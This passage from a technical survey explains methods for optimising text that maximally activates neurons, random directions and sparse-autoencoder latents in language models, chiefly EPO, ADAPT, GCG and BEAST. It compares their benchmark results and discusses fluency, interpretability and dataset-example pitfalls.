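If "bank" is in the beam, nearly every extension has an activation of 0, and repeating "bank" looks like the best choice. Cardoso and colleagues predict that, for any latent that responds to a single token, the search will likewise fill the rest of the text with copies of that token. The better solution begins with "river", but that word has an activation of 0 until "bank" follows it, so the search ranks it no higher than any other word that leaves the latent inactive.

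Scoring the text by its highest activation at any token would keep new tokens from lowering the score. But tokens added after "bank" can't change the activation there, so the useful context has to come before the word.

Inserting tokens in the middle makes this possible. Starting from "bank", the search can insert "river" in front of it and then "muddy" in front of that, while still reading the activation at "bank". Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, starts with a beam search that appends tokens and also inserts them this way. To insert a token, it picks a random position and draws from the model's prediction for that position.

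Insertions give up some of BEAST's advantages. The model predicts the new token only from the words to its left, so the token may not fit the words to its right. For a word inserted between "muddy" and "bank", the model might rank "boots" as high as "river", which would produce the unnatural "muddy boots bank". An insertion also changes the computation for every later token, so a program can reuse less stored computation. Appending alone is a reasonable choice for some latents, since BEAST without insertions beat GCG on about 44% of those that Cardoso and colleagues tested.

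## Finding text that activates a chosen neuron or direction

Researchers often examine a neuron in an image model by collecting the dataset images that activate it most. Those images usually have several things in common, and the neuron may respond to only one of them. Feature visualisation can help identify which one, because it builds an image from scratch by adding only what raises the activation. In one example from *Feature Visualization*, the dataset images suggested that a unit detected baseballs, while the optimised image suggested stripes. In another, the question was whether the unit detected clouds or fluffy textures in general.

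Even for images, optimisation with no constraints produces noise full of fine patterns that activate the unit but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* places the possible remedies on a spectrum from weak to strong constraints. Stronger constraints make the images more realistic but bring back misleading correlations, and searching a dataset is the strongest constraint of all. Text involves the same trade-off, and is harder to optimise because tokens are discrete.

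### Why early attempts with text fell short

The simplest approach is to optimise embeddings freely and then replace each one with the nearest real word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small recurrent network trained on image captions. The optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word, where 1 would mean the same direction. After replacement, the text activated the target neurons less than phrases found by searching a corpus did.

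Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, compared how strongly continuous inputs and real tokens activate neurons in BERT, Google's 2018 fill-in-the-blank language model. For each of 924 neurons, they optimised a single continuous input and also tested every token in the vocabulary. The continuous inputs gave an average activation of 42.5, while the best real tokens gave 1.28. For 99.7% of the neurons, the token nearest to the optimised input was not the one that activated the neuron most.

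Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single words are poor explanations of single neurons, but they acknowledge that the optimised inputs may be adversarial, like the noise that unconstrained optimisation produces in image models. The more than thirtyfold gap is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it seems, because BERT never receives such vectors in normal use.

Poerner and colleagues had more success with the Gumbel-softmax, gradually lowering the temperature so that each blend approached a single token. The resulting phrases activated neurons more strongly than those found by searching the corpus. Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same technique to BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*, but the results were unpredictable. They started the search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated a neuron, yet it often ended with a lower activation than it started with.

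To find out why, they let the search change only one word and compared its choice with every token in the vocabulary. In one sentence, "hands" was the best choice, but the blend gave it very little weight early on. As the temperature fell, the search could no longer return to "hands" and was left with three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. In another case, the best token was "for", but tokens with similar embeddings had little effect, so a search moving gradually through embedding space had nothing to guide it towards "for".

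### The objective and the algorithm

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) is the extension of GCG that Thompson and colleagues developed. It avoids rounding because every prompt it considers consists of real tokens. To balance activation against fluency, it looks for a prompt $t$ that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the value of the chosen feature and $C(t)$ is the cross-entropy of the prompt, the logarithm of its perplexity. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the activation must rise to make up for less fluent text. If $\lambda$ is 2, a change that raises the cross-entropy by 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the activation by more than 2.

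The feature can come from one model while another is used to measure fluency, provided both use the same tokeniser. Thompson and colleagues found that measuring fluency with a larger model made the texts easier to understand, but their published experiments used Pythia-12B for both purposes.

EPO doesn't commit to one value of $\lambda$. It keeps a population of $M$ prompts, one for each of $M$ values, and repeats the following steps:

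1. From each prompt, generate $r$ candidates as GCG does, with shortlists of $k$ tokens based on the gradient of the whole objective, including the cross-entropy term. These candidates are the prompt's children.
2. Run the model on all $Mr$ children to find their exact activations and cross-entropies.
3. For each value of $\lambda$, select the child with the highest $L_\lambda$. The selected children become the next population.

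In step 3, every child is a candidate for every $\lambda$, whichever prompt it came from. A prompt found while searching for fluent text can therefore become the starting point for a search that puts more weight on activation. The same child can also be selected for several values of $\lambda$. When Thompson and colleagues required a different child for each value, the results were substantially worse. With only one prompt and $\lambda = 0$, EPO is the same as GCG.

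Like GCG, EPO often gets stuck in local minima, so it periodically restarts from a single prompt. It draws a random $\lambda$ from a set range, keeps the prompt that scores best for that value, and discards the others. This temporarily worsens the results for most values of $\lambda$, but the population has typically improved for all of them within ten iterations.

### The Pareto frontier

EPO returns the prompts for which it found no alternative that was both more fluent and more activating. These prompts form a Pareto frontier, and the user can choose among them after the search.

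Thompson and colleagues give an example in which the feature is a model output, the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. A positive value means that "dog" is the most likely next token. They excluded prompts containing the letters "dog" because the search would otherwise often just repeat the target word. The table below shows scores calculated for three prompts from the published frontier at three values of $\lambda$, with the best score in each column in bold.

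| Prompt | Perplexity | $C(t)$ | $f(t)$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 91 | 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | −3.5 | **−44.1** |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 208 | 5.3 | 3.24 | 2.7 | **−2.1** | −50.1 |
| A variant of the second prompt with code symbols mixed in | 6,718 | 8.8 | 4.57 | **3.7** | −4.2 | −83.6 |

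Each prompt scores best for one value of $\lambda$. The first reads most like ordinary English, and the second shows the link with dogs most clearly because it contains "canine". The third has the highest logit difference, but its symbols do little to help a human reader understand it.

A single $\lambda$ wouldn't suit all features, because some gain more activation than others from less fluent text. For one neuron in layer 7, raising the prompt's perplexity from 41 to 112 increased the activation by 1.76. For one in layer 12, raising it from 85 to 642 increased the activation by only 1.05. With $\lambda = 1$, the search would select the less fluent prompt for the first neuron and the more fluent one for the second. Activations can also differ greatly in scale between features. If they run into the hundreds, even a $\lambda$ of 10 has little effect.

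### What a run costs

The main experiments use random starting prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of $\lambda$, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each prompt has 32 children, $k$ is 512, and the search runs for 300 iterations with a restart every 30. This gives 8 × 32 × 300 = 76,800 candidates, less than a third as many as in an original GCG run. One search takes about 200 seconds on a single RTX A6000.

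Thompson and colleagues chose these settings to encourage exploration and did not tune them systematically. They report that poor settings prevent EPO from producing fluent text. In their experience, a smaller $k$ makes the search converge faster but makes the text much less fluent.

### The "example" neuron

The most detailed case concerns L10.N5, which is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. Activations above 5 almost always came from text that introduces an example:

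| Trigger at or near the end of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(eg" | 4.95 | 5.93 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 9.66 | 7.64 |
| "For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

EPO also found the misspelling "exmaple". These triggers suggest that the neuron responds to a function of language rather than to one word or spelling.

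The combined triggers, such as "example f.ie.", are harder to interpret. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and activates more strongly when more than one is present. The published activations only partly support this. "example f.ie." reaches 7.43, hardly more than the ordinary phrase "so for example", and the highest activation comes from a prompt that ends with a plain "example,". The rest of the text differs between prompts, so the context may explain the differences in activation. Putting each phrase at the end of the same sentence would be a better test.

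Each run's highest activation varied widely across the 60 runs, from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. A low-scoring run can mislead interpretation, because many kinds of unrelated text can produce activations up to 5 in this neuron. Someone who ran EPO once and got 2.4 might conclude that the neuron had nothing to do with examples. Running all 60 searches takes more than three hours, at 200 seconds each.

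Thompson and colleagues then compared the results with the 64 excerpts that activated the neuron most among 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for 12-token excerpts, EPO's activations were 1 to 1.5 units higher. Its advantage therefore did not come entirely from gibberish, although establishing this took 60 runs. EPO also found much higher activations in less natural text, where the dataset had no examples.

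### Random directions, where the dataset did slightly better

EPO had less success in a broader test on the residual stream. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and looked for text whose residual vector pointed as far as possible along each direction. They compared EPO with 1,024 prompts of random tokens and with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile.

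Some directions are much easier to align with than others. To make them comparable, the researchers converted each alignment $a$ into a standard score,

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the random prompts for that direction.

EPO reached the highest alignments when cross-entropy had no limit. When the researchers counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the average for 12-token excerpts, the dataset scan did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. So optimisation had no advantage here for text that resembles the training data.

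The comparison slightly favoured the dataset, because the researchers did not apply the same limit to its excerpts. About 2% of ordinary excerpts would exceed 6 if their cross-entropies follow a bell curve, and the excerpts that align best with an arbitrary direction may do so more often. Also, unlike a neuron, a random direction may not correspond to anything the model uses. Many unrelated kinds of text may therefore align with it moderately well, which would favour a scan of varied text. The result doesn't contradict the one for L10.N5, but it shows that the search won't necessarily have the same advantage in fluent text for other features.

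### Choosing between optimisation and a dataset

Whether EPO or a dataset scan takes less computation depends mainly on how many features someone wants to study. One EPO run processes 76,800 candidates of 12 tokens, or about 920,000 tokens, and the gradients add less than a tenth to the computation. Scanning 500 million tokens therefore takes roughly as much computation as 540 runs. A single scan can record the most activating excerpts for thousands of features at once, but EPO needs a new search for each. If each feature needs 60 runs, as L10.N5 did, the scan takes about as much computation as studying nine features with EPO.

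Optimisation takes less compute than scanning when the target is a single feature, especially one that nobody had in mind during an earlier scan. Cardoso and colleagues mention directions obtained by other methods and combinations of several latents as targets for which a new scan would take too much compute. For these, the researcher can change $f$ and search again.

Optimisation also has an advantage over scanning a dataset when triggers are rare. If a phrase occurs once in a billion tokens, a scan of 500 million tokens has about a 39% chance of including it, and no scan will include a phrase that nobody has written. EPO can build both kinds of phrase from tokens in the vocabulary. However, its results vary between runs, which shows that it may also miss triggers, so neither method can establish that a neuron has no others.

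Third, the dataset may not contain concepts separately. If a collection of French text consists entirely of recipes, its top examples can't show whether a neuron responds to French or to cooking, while an optimised text could contain one without the other. The opposite problem arises when a neuron responds to concepts that rarely appear together. Poerner and colleagues studied a neuron that helps their caption model predict the word "race". The corpus search returned a phrase about horse racing, but the optimised phrase contained words for both horses and motorcycles and activated the neuron more strongly.

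EPO's fluency term weakens this advantage. Text scores as more fluent when it resembles the language model's training data, so a high $\lambda$ favours prompts that include words that usually accompany the important ones. If recipes make up most of the French in that data, a fluent French prompt may include cooking terms. A low $\lambda$ reduces this bias but allows stranger text. Comparing prompts along the frontier can help, since a word that disappears as $\lambda$ falls may have been there only for fluency.

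Higher activation also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that strongly activated a unit in an image model, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it. People chose correctly 92% of the time after seeing natural images and 82% after seeing optimised ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

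The new photographs were natural, so this test is useful for people who want to predict a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. It doesn't measure how well optimised inputs help people predict behaviour on unusual inputs, where Thompson and colleagues expect EPO to be most useful. The test also used images, and people may find optimised text easier or harder to interpret.

### Do extreme inputs misrepresent what a neuron does?

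A neuron's strongest activations may not show what it usually does. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 on one token in a million, always in a phrase such as "for example", and an activation of 2 on one token in a thousand, in unrelated text. Over a million tokens, the weaker activations total 2,000 and the strong one only 8. A search for the maximum would find the "for example" phrases and miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to. L10.N5 has this problem to some degree, because its interpretation as a neuron that responds to examples applies mainly above an activation of 5.

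Even the prompts that most strongly activated L3.N1000, neuron 1,000 in layer 3, had no clear pattern. Some of the optimised prompts contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem". Others contained numbered list items, and the word "depending" also had a strong effect. Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does, although EPO found prompts that activated it more strongly than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6.

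Dataset examples can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In a dataset of Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date, and in novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one dataset would have reached a confident but incomplete interpretation.

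To test how common this was, the researchers took sentences from four text collections and showed annotators sets of ten, either the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones, without saying which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets but only 14% of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern usually changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

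Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets. A recognisable theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a component represents that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges its representations. Sentences about similar things lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy different regions, which explains why the top sentences form a different group in each.

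The objection about extremes therefore applies to both methods, but it is easier to address with a dataset. Once a scan has recorded the activations, researchers can check whether an interpretation holds at moderate values as well as the highest ones. To do the same with EPO, they would need a different objective, such as reaching a chosen activation instead of the maximum.

Optimisation can at least produce more varied extremes. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image showed eyes and the curved top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several images together and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The dataset images that activated the unit included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. EPO has no such reward, but it gets some variety because runs from different starting prompts often end at different prompts.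 Thompson and colleagues would like future searches to look for prompts that activate the same feature through different earlier components of the model.

### Finding which tokens matter

A strongly activating prompt usually contains tokens that have no effect, whether it comes from EPO or from a dataset. Thompson and colleagues identify the important ones by substitution. They replace one token at a time, run the model on each altered prompt and record how much the activation falls. For each position, they use the gradient to choose 32 replacements, as in EPO itself, and report two numbers:

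$$D_i^{\text{worst}} = f(t) - \min_v f(t_{i \to v}), \qquad D_i^{\text{best}} = f(t) - \max_v f(t_{i \to v}).$$

Here $t_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$. The first number is the largest fall in activation among the 32 replacements, and the second is the smallest.

Suppose the prompt "prices vary, for example" gives a neuron an activation of 8. Substitution at three of its positions might give these results:

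| Token replaced | Lowest activation | Highest activation | $D^{\text{worst}}$ | $D^{\text{best}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prices" | 7.7 | 8.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| "for" | 4.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| "example" | 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The token "prices" hardly matters, and its negative value means that one replacement would improve the prompt. At "for", a bad replacement halves the activation but a good one leaves it almost unchanged, so the position matters more than the exact token. No replacement for "example" comes close to the original activation, so the neuron depends on that token.

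This takes 12 × 32 = 384 forward passes for a 12-token prompt, about 0.5% of the number in an EPO run. Thompson and colleagues applied it to prompts for three neurons. The neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end, while those in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier context. The function of L3.N1000 remains unclear, but it too depended mostly on the last few tokens, which narrows down where to look.

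Substitution also helps distinguish between correlated concepts. If a dataset example is a recipe in French, replacing the cooking words with other French words shows whether the neuron still activates without the recipe. Altering a natural example and running the model again can therefore be enough to separate a cause from a correlation, without an optimised text.

The 32 replacements are tokens shortlisted using the gradient to keep the activation high. They may not include the most damaging tokens, so $D^{\text{worst}}$ may understate how much a position matters. The shortlist can also miss a good alternative, which would make the original token seem more essential than it is.

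Changing one token at a time can also hide a cause. If a prompt contains both "i.e." and "for example" and either is enough to activate the neuron, replacing one barely lowers the activation because the other remains. Both phrases then seem unimportant, although removing them together would reduce the activation to almost nothing. In the earlier "giraffe" example, replacing either "gir" or "affe" removes most of the activation, so both tokens get nearly full credit for an effect that neither has alone. To tell these cases apart, we have to replace the tokens together as well as separately.

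## Finding text that activates sparse autoencoder latents

EPO found texts that strongly activated L3.N1000 but shared no clear pattern, possibly because that neuron has no single function. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get latents that each stand for one concept. If a latent does stand for one concept, the texts that activate it should have an obvious theme. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists the dataset examples that most activate each latent in several open models, how often the latent is active, and an automatically written description. Researchers can compare a search result with the strongest activation listed there.

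In one respect latents are harder to optimise than neurons. The SAEs that Google published for Gemma 2 2B compute each latent in two stages,

$$a = w \cdot r + b, \qquad f = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the residual vector, $w$ is the latent's direction, and $b$ and $\theta$ are constants. On most text $a$ is below the threshold $\theta$, so $f$ is 0 and its gradient is 0 too. With a threshold of 5, a prompt with $a = 4.9$ scores the same as one with $a = -30$, and neither gives the search a slope to follow. Maximising $a$ instead of $f$ restores the slope. Some of the activations that Graham and colleagues report are negative, which $f$ can never be, so they evidently measured something close to $a$.

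Even then the gradient can mislead, because the latents' directions overlap and the search may drift towards text that activates another latent. Cardoso and colleagues compare the search for some latents to looking for a needle in a haystack, especially when a latent is rarely active and responds to a single token. Their GCG runs tested 9,600 candidates per latent, with 32 candidates for each of six prompts in each of 50 iterations. If a run drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, it would have less than a 4% chance of trying the one token that matters. If the gradient put that token on every shortlist of 512, the run would try it about 19 times. Success with these latents therefore depends almost entirely on whether the token makes the shortlist.

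Other latents are easier to search for. A latent for German text may respond a little to the first German word and more to each one after it, so the search can improve step by step. To cover this range, Graham and colleagues sort latents by how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they activate on a single token or across a passage.

### Two additions to EPO

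In 2024, Shabalin and colleagues applied EPO, previously used on neurons, to latents in a small Gemma model. Cardoso and colleagues say the method transferred well and produced moderately interpretable prompts.

Graham and colleagues then tried to make the texts more fluent without losing activation. EPO changes one token at a time, but reaching a text that is both fluent and strongly activating may require changing several tokens at once. They therefore paused the search at intervals and used another language model to make larger changes.

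In their first variant, EPO-Assist, that model is GPT-4o. Every 50 iterations, it receives EPO's current texts, ranked by activation, and is instructed to write grammatical paraphrases of the highest-ranked ones, along with texts that test different guesses about what activates the latent. The new texts join the population and the gradient search continues. The prompt omits the latent's published description, so GPT-4o has to infer any pattern from EPO's texts.

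EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that fills in missing tokens from the words on both sides. Every 15 iterations, the method freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the grammar, and LLaDA refills the rest. In the benchmark's 36-token texts, about 16 tokens stay and 20 change.

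LLaDA reads in both directions, so it is less likely to produce a mismatch like "muddy boots bank" in the earlier example. But freezing tokens based on their own activation can discard useful context. In "river bank", the latent was active only at "bank", so "river" would remain only by chance or if LLaDA wrote it again.

Neither addition takes much time. On an RTX A6000, one EPO iteration takes 1.05 seconds, a call to LLaDA takes 0.55 seconds and a call to GPT-4o takes 6.8 seconds. Over 150 iterations, LLaDA adds about 3% to the running time and GPT-4o about 13%.

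### The latent benchmark

Graham and colleagues chose the benchmark's 205 latents by hand, about half from Gemma 2 2B and half from Llama 3.1 8B. Their published comparison of methods covers the 102 Gemma latents. A method's score on a latent is the highest activation it achieves with a text whose cross-entropy is between 3 and 9, divided by the highest activation in the dataset.

GPT-4o also served as a baseline, writing texts from the latent's published description and top dataset examples without measuring the texts' effects.

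| Method | Latents with a text in range | Mean score of texts in range | How often EPO beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 101 | 3.11 | |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 3.56 | 38.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 3.79 | 37.0% |
| GCG | 80 | 2.11 | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.45 | 97.3% |
| Dataset examples | 99 | 0.85 | 95.1% |

The appendix gives EPO's win rate over the dataset as 95.9% instead of 95.1%, which fits better with the 4.1% reported for the dataset beating EPO. Either way, EPO nearly always found a reasonably predictable text that activated the latent more than the best dataset example. EPO's advantage is much clearer here than for random directions, where Thompson and colleagues found that dataset examples did slightly better once they limited cross-entropy, though their limit was stricter (6 rather than 9).

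The win rates exclude latents for which one of the methods had no text in range. GCG had no text in range for 22 of the 102 latents, so its 92.4% loss rate understates how often it fails to produce readable text.

The win rates are more reliable evidence than the mean scores. Scores are divided by the dataset's maximum, so no dataset example should score above 1, but one scores 35. For at least some latents, the divisor must therefore come from a different measurement. This error distorts the means but not the win rates, because two texts compared on the same latent have the same divisor.

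EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%, while EPO-Assist won on 57% and lost on 38%. With about 100 latents, the 95% confidence interval for EPO-Assist's win rate is 47% to 66%, so its advantage over plain EPO is uncertain. The interval for EPO-Inpainting starts just above 50%.

Optimised texts activated latents more strongly than dataset texts did, by the largest margin for latents that respond to many different words. This is probably because, when a latent responds to only one word, the dataset already contains that word, which leaves less room for improvement. A latent for a broad theme can respond to combinations of words that nobody has written.

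Some of the texts changed the interpretation of a latent. Neuronpedia's description of one latent was misleading, and the texts GPT-4o wrote from that description activated the latent weakly. Texts from the EPO methods showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". For another latent, the top dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but texts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Anyone can confirm both findings with a few forward passes. The findings show that the published interpretations were wrong or too narrow, though the new ones may also be incomplete.

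### Changing how a story continues

The benchmark also includes a task that doesn't involve latents. Graham and colleagues wrote 100 short stories, each with one editable sentence and a later sentence that stops just before a word the model has to predict. The goal is to change the editable sentence so that a different word becomes more likely. The rest of the story stays fixed, so the edit should also make sense in context.

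In one story, a hiker reaches a summit either "triumphant" or "injured". EPO changed the sentence about his preparations to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which makes the injury plausible. In the earlier healthcare story, it used "shingles" to suggest the medical sense of "rash".

The researchers inspected 20 stories by hand and found one such change of meaning for EPO and two for GCG. Putting the target word itself into the editable sentence was a cruder and much more common shortcut. Both methods did this in 8 of the 20 stories, while EPO-Assist did so in 2. A search can prevent this by rejecting candidates that contain the word, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog". Double meanings are harder to exclude because nobody can list them in advance.

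Asking GPT-4o directly worked better than searching on this task. Among texts in the accepted cross-entropy range, GPT-4o's sentences shifted the prediction more than EPO's in 87.5% of stories. GPT-4o knew the target word and could reason about the plot, whereas the helper in EPO-Assist did not know the target. Gradients are more useful when nobody can guess from the context what the model responds to, for example when a latent is mislabelled.

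### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT around the observation that GCG and BEAST often fail on different latents. ADAPT starts with a beam search, then improves the resulting prompts by replacing tokens. It divides the prompts into groups that never exchange material, so that they don't all become variants of one another.

```
input: latent f, number of groups G, iterations T

P = the best prompts from a separate beam search for each group

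repeat T times:
    choose at random: gradient or model
    if gradient:
        make candidates by GCG-style replacement in each prompt
    if model:
        make candidates with tokens drawn from the model's predictions
    score each candidate by its activation minus a fluency penalty
    for each group:
        put its best prompts so far in its protected places
    fill the free places with the candidates that improve most
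        on the previous best of their own group
    P = all the prompts kept

return the prompt in P with the highest activation
```

Each kind of replacement finds useful tokens that the other misses. For example, sampling from the model often produces useful punctuation tokens that rank too low by gradient for GCG to try. Model-sampled replacements also need no backward pass, so ADAPT works on 20 prompts in those iterations instead of 10.

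The rule for free places favours groups that are still improving. If one group's best activation rises from 40 to 42 and another's rises from 5 to 12, the rule favours the second group, although an ordinary greedy search would discard it because its activation is much lower. The first group still keeps its progress, because each of the three groups has two protected places. No group can take more than twice its even share of the free places.

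The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises during the search. At iteration $t$, a candidate $c$ scores

$$f(c) - \lambda_t \max(0,\, C(c) - \tau), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}},$$

where $C(c)$ is its cross-entropy and $\tau$ is a level below which text incurs no penalty. The constant $t_{\text{mid}}$ sets when the weight rises fastest and $s$ sets how sharply. With $\lambda_{\max} = 3$, $s = 1$ and $t_{\text{mid}} = 15$, the weight is about 0.0001 at iteration 5, 1.5 at iteration 15 and almost 3 at iteration 25. The search can therefore pass through gibberish early on to find the pattern that activates the latent, then make the text more natural.

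Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They ranked the texts by activation alone, with no limit on cross-entropy. The table lists each pair of methods, with the more successful one first.

| More successful method | Compared with | Share of latents on which it won |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
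| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. This may be because gradients from late layers pass through more nonlinear operations back to the input, which makes the first-order estimate that GCG uses, and BEAST doesn't, less reliable. ADAPT matched or beat the others in every layer, and its performance varied less with depth.

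ADAPT's settings also imply that it tested more than 20,000 candidates per latent, counting the beam search, compared with GCG's 9,600. Many of the extra candidates are short texts that take little computation, but the larger number of tests may explain some of the 70.4% win rate. The margin over BEAST is more convincing, since BEAST tested roughly 37,000 candidates and still lost on 84% of latents.

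### Why GCG beats EPO in one study and loses in the other

EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents in the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, while GCG beat EPO on 63.2% in the one by Cardoso and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the fluency filter that Graham and colleagues use. It discards text outside an accepted range, which removes 59% of GCG's texts but only 10% of EPO's. Without a filter, EPO's search for fluent texts with lower activations doesn't improve its score.

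But the filter can't be the whole explanation. Even before filtering, EPO's texts in the first study had a mean score of 3.33 and GCG's had 2.18. Graham and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the average activation over the whole text as the objective, instead of the highest activation at any token. GCG then beat EPO on 68.4% of latents with the filter still in place.

The number of attempts fits the results better, since the method with more texts outperformed the other in both comparisons. In the main experiment, Graham and colleagues ran GCG as a version of EPO with a population of one instead of eight, and the results include 306 texts from GCG and 838 from EPO. For average activation, the results include 2,391 texts from GCG and 1,196 from EPO.

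Cardoso and colleagues gave GCG and EPO six prompts each. They improved the six GCG prompts independently and reported the best one. EPO selects its six from a common pool, so they soon become variants of the same prompt. Independent attempts help when a search often gets stuck. If one attempt has a 30% chance of finding the right pattern, six independent attempts have an 88% chance that at least one finds it, while six variants of one prompt may have little more than a 30% chance.

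The results therefore don't establish that either method is better in general. Researchers should run several independent searches if they want the strongest activation, and include a fluency term if they need readable text, because GCG often produces none.

### Does fluent text explain a latent better?

The two groups disagree about whether readable text is worth this effort. Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur when people use the model, reveal more about its mechanisms, and represent more general patterns. Cardoso and colleagues reply that much of the demand for fluency comes from attacks, where text has to get past filters that block gibberish. There are also many ways to make a model produce a given output, some unrelated to the mechanism under study, but a search that targets a latent directly already specifies the mechanism.

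They tested two possible benefits of a fluency penalty, one of which was that it might keep the search out of local minima by steering it away from gibberish. But when they added penalties with weights from 0.3 to 9 to GCG, larger weights lowered the activations across a set of 50 mostly difficult latents. These penalties applied from the start, so the result isn't evidence against ADAPT's late penalty.

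Fluent prompts might also be easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged the prompts that GCG, GCG with a penalty of weight 1, and ADAPT found for 60 latents. For each latent, they saw an explanation written by the researchers and the top dataset examples, followed by the three prompts in random order. They rated each prompt from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples). The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

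For ordinary GCG, prompts with higher activations relative to the dataset had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Nearly all the prompts whose activations exceeded the dataset's maximum were interpretable. The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings, but ADAPT's prompts had significantly higher ratings than GCG's.

This is good evidence that strong activation usually comes from the latent's real pattern and not from meaningless artefacts. The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers added ten latents with especially high activations to the original 50, and a wider range of values tends to raise a correlation. The finding that the penalty didn't help also applies to only one weight. A weight of 1 would hardly affect latents in the later layers that have very large activations.

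More importantly, the raters knew the explanation before they saw the prompts, so they judged whether a text fit a known pattern, which is easier than working out an unknown one. To test whether people can work out the pattern, raters would have to guess the explanation from the prompt alone, or predict which new texts activate the latent, as people did with images in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

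The disagreement is partly about what the text is for. A disjointed list of words can show that a latent responds to magnets, but it is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know what kind of ordinary message might activate a latent linked to unwanted behaviour.

### Activating two latents at once

The same search can target a combination of latents, which a list of top examples for each latent can't cover. Adding the two activations is the obvious objective, but the search may then raise one and ignore the other. Cardoso and colleagues follow Shabalin and colleagues in maximising

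$$\left(f_i^{0.1} + f_j^{0.1}\right)^{10},$$

which strongly favours balance. Activations of 5 and 5 give 5,120, while 9 and 1 give about 3,260 and 20 and 0 give only 20.

The objective measures both activations at the same position, so two latents that each respond only to their own word can't both activate strongly. Pairs worked when one latent responded to a particular word and the other to a broader context. For example, for a latent for the Marvel films and one for the words "bit" and "little", the search produced a prompt that mentions the Avengers and ends in "bits". For Marvel and magnets, it produced the phrase "Stark magnet", which refers to the Marvel character Tony Stark. The paper shows only three such pairs, which is enough to show that the approach can work but not how often.

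### Optimising a label instead of a text

Text that activates a feature still has to be interpreted. In *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent*, Schulz and Fallows (2025) use gradients to search directly for a one-word label that interprets the feature. A good label should let a reader predict which words activate the feature. Schulz and Fallows use Llama 3 8B Instruct as the reader and ask it whether each word in a set of sentences is an example of the labelled concept.

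During the search, the label is a blend of tokens with weights $p$, similar to the blends in GBDA. Let $m_t$ be the probability that the model answers yes for word $t$, and let $f_t$ be 1 if the feature is active on that word and 0 otherwise. The loss has three parts:

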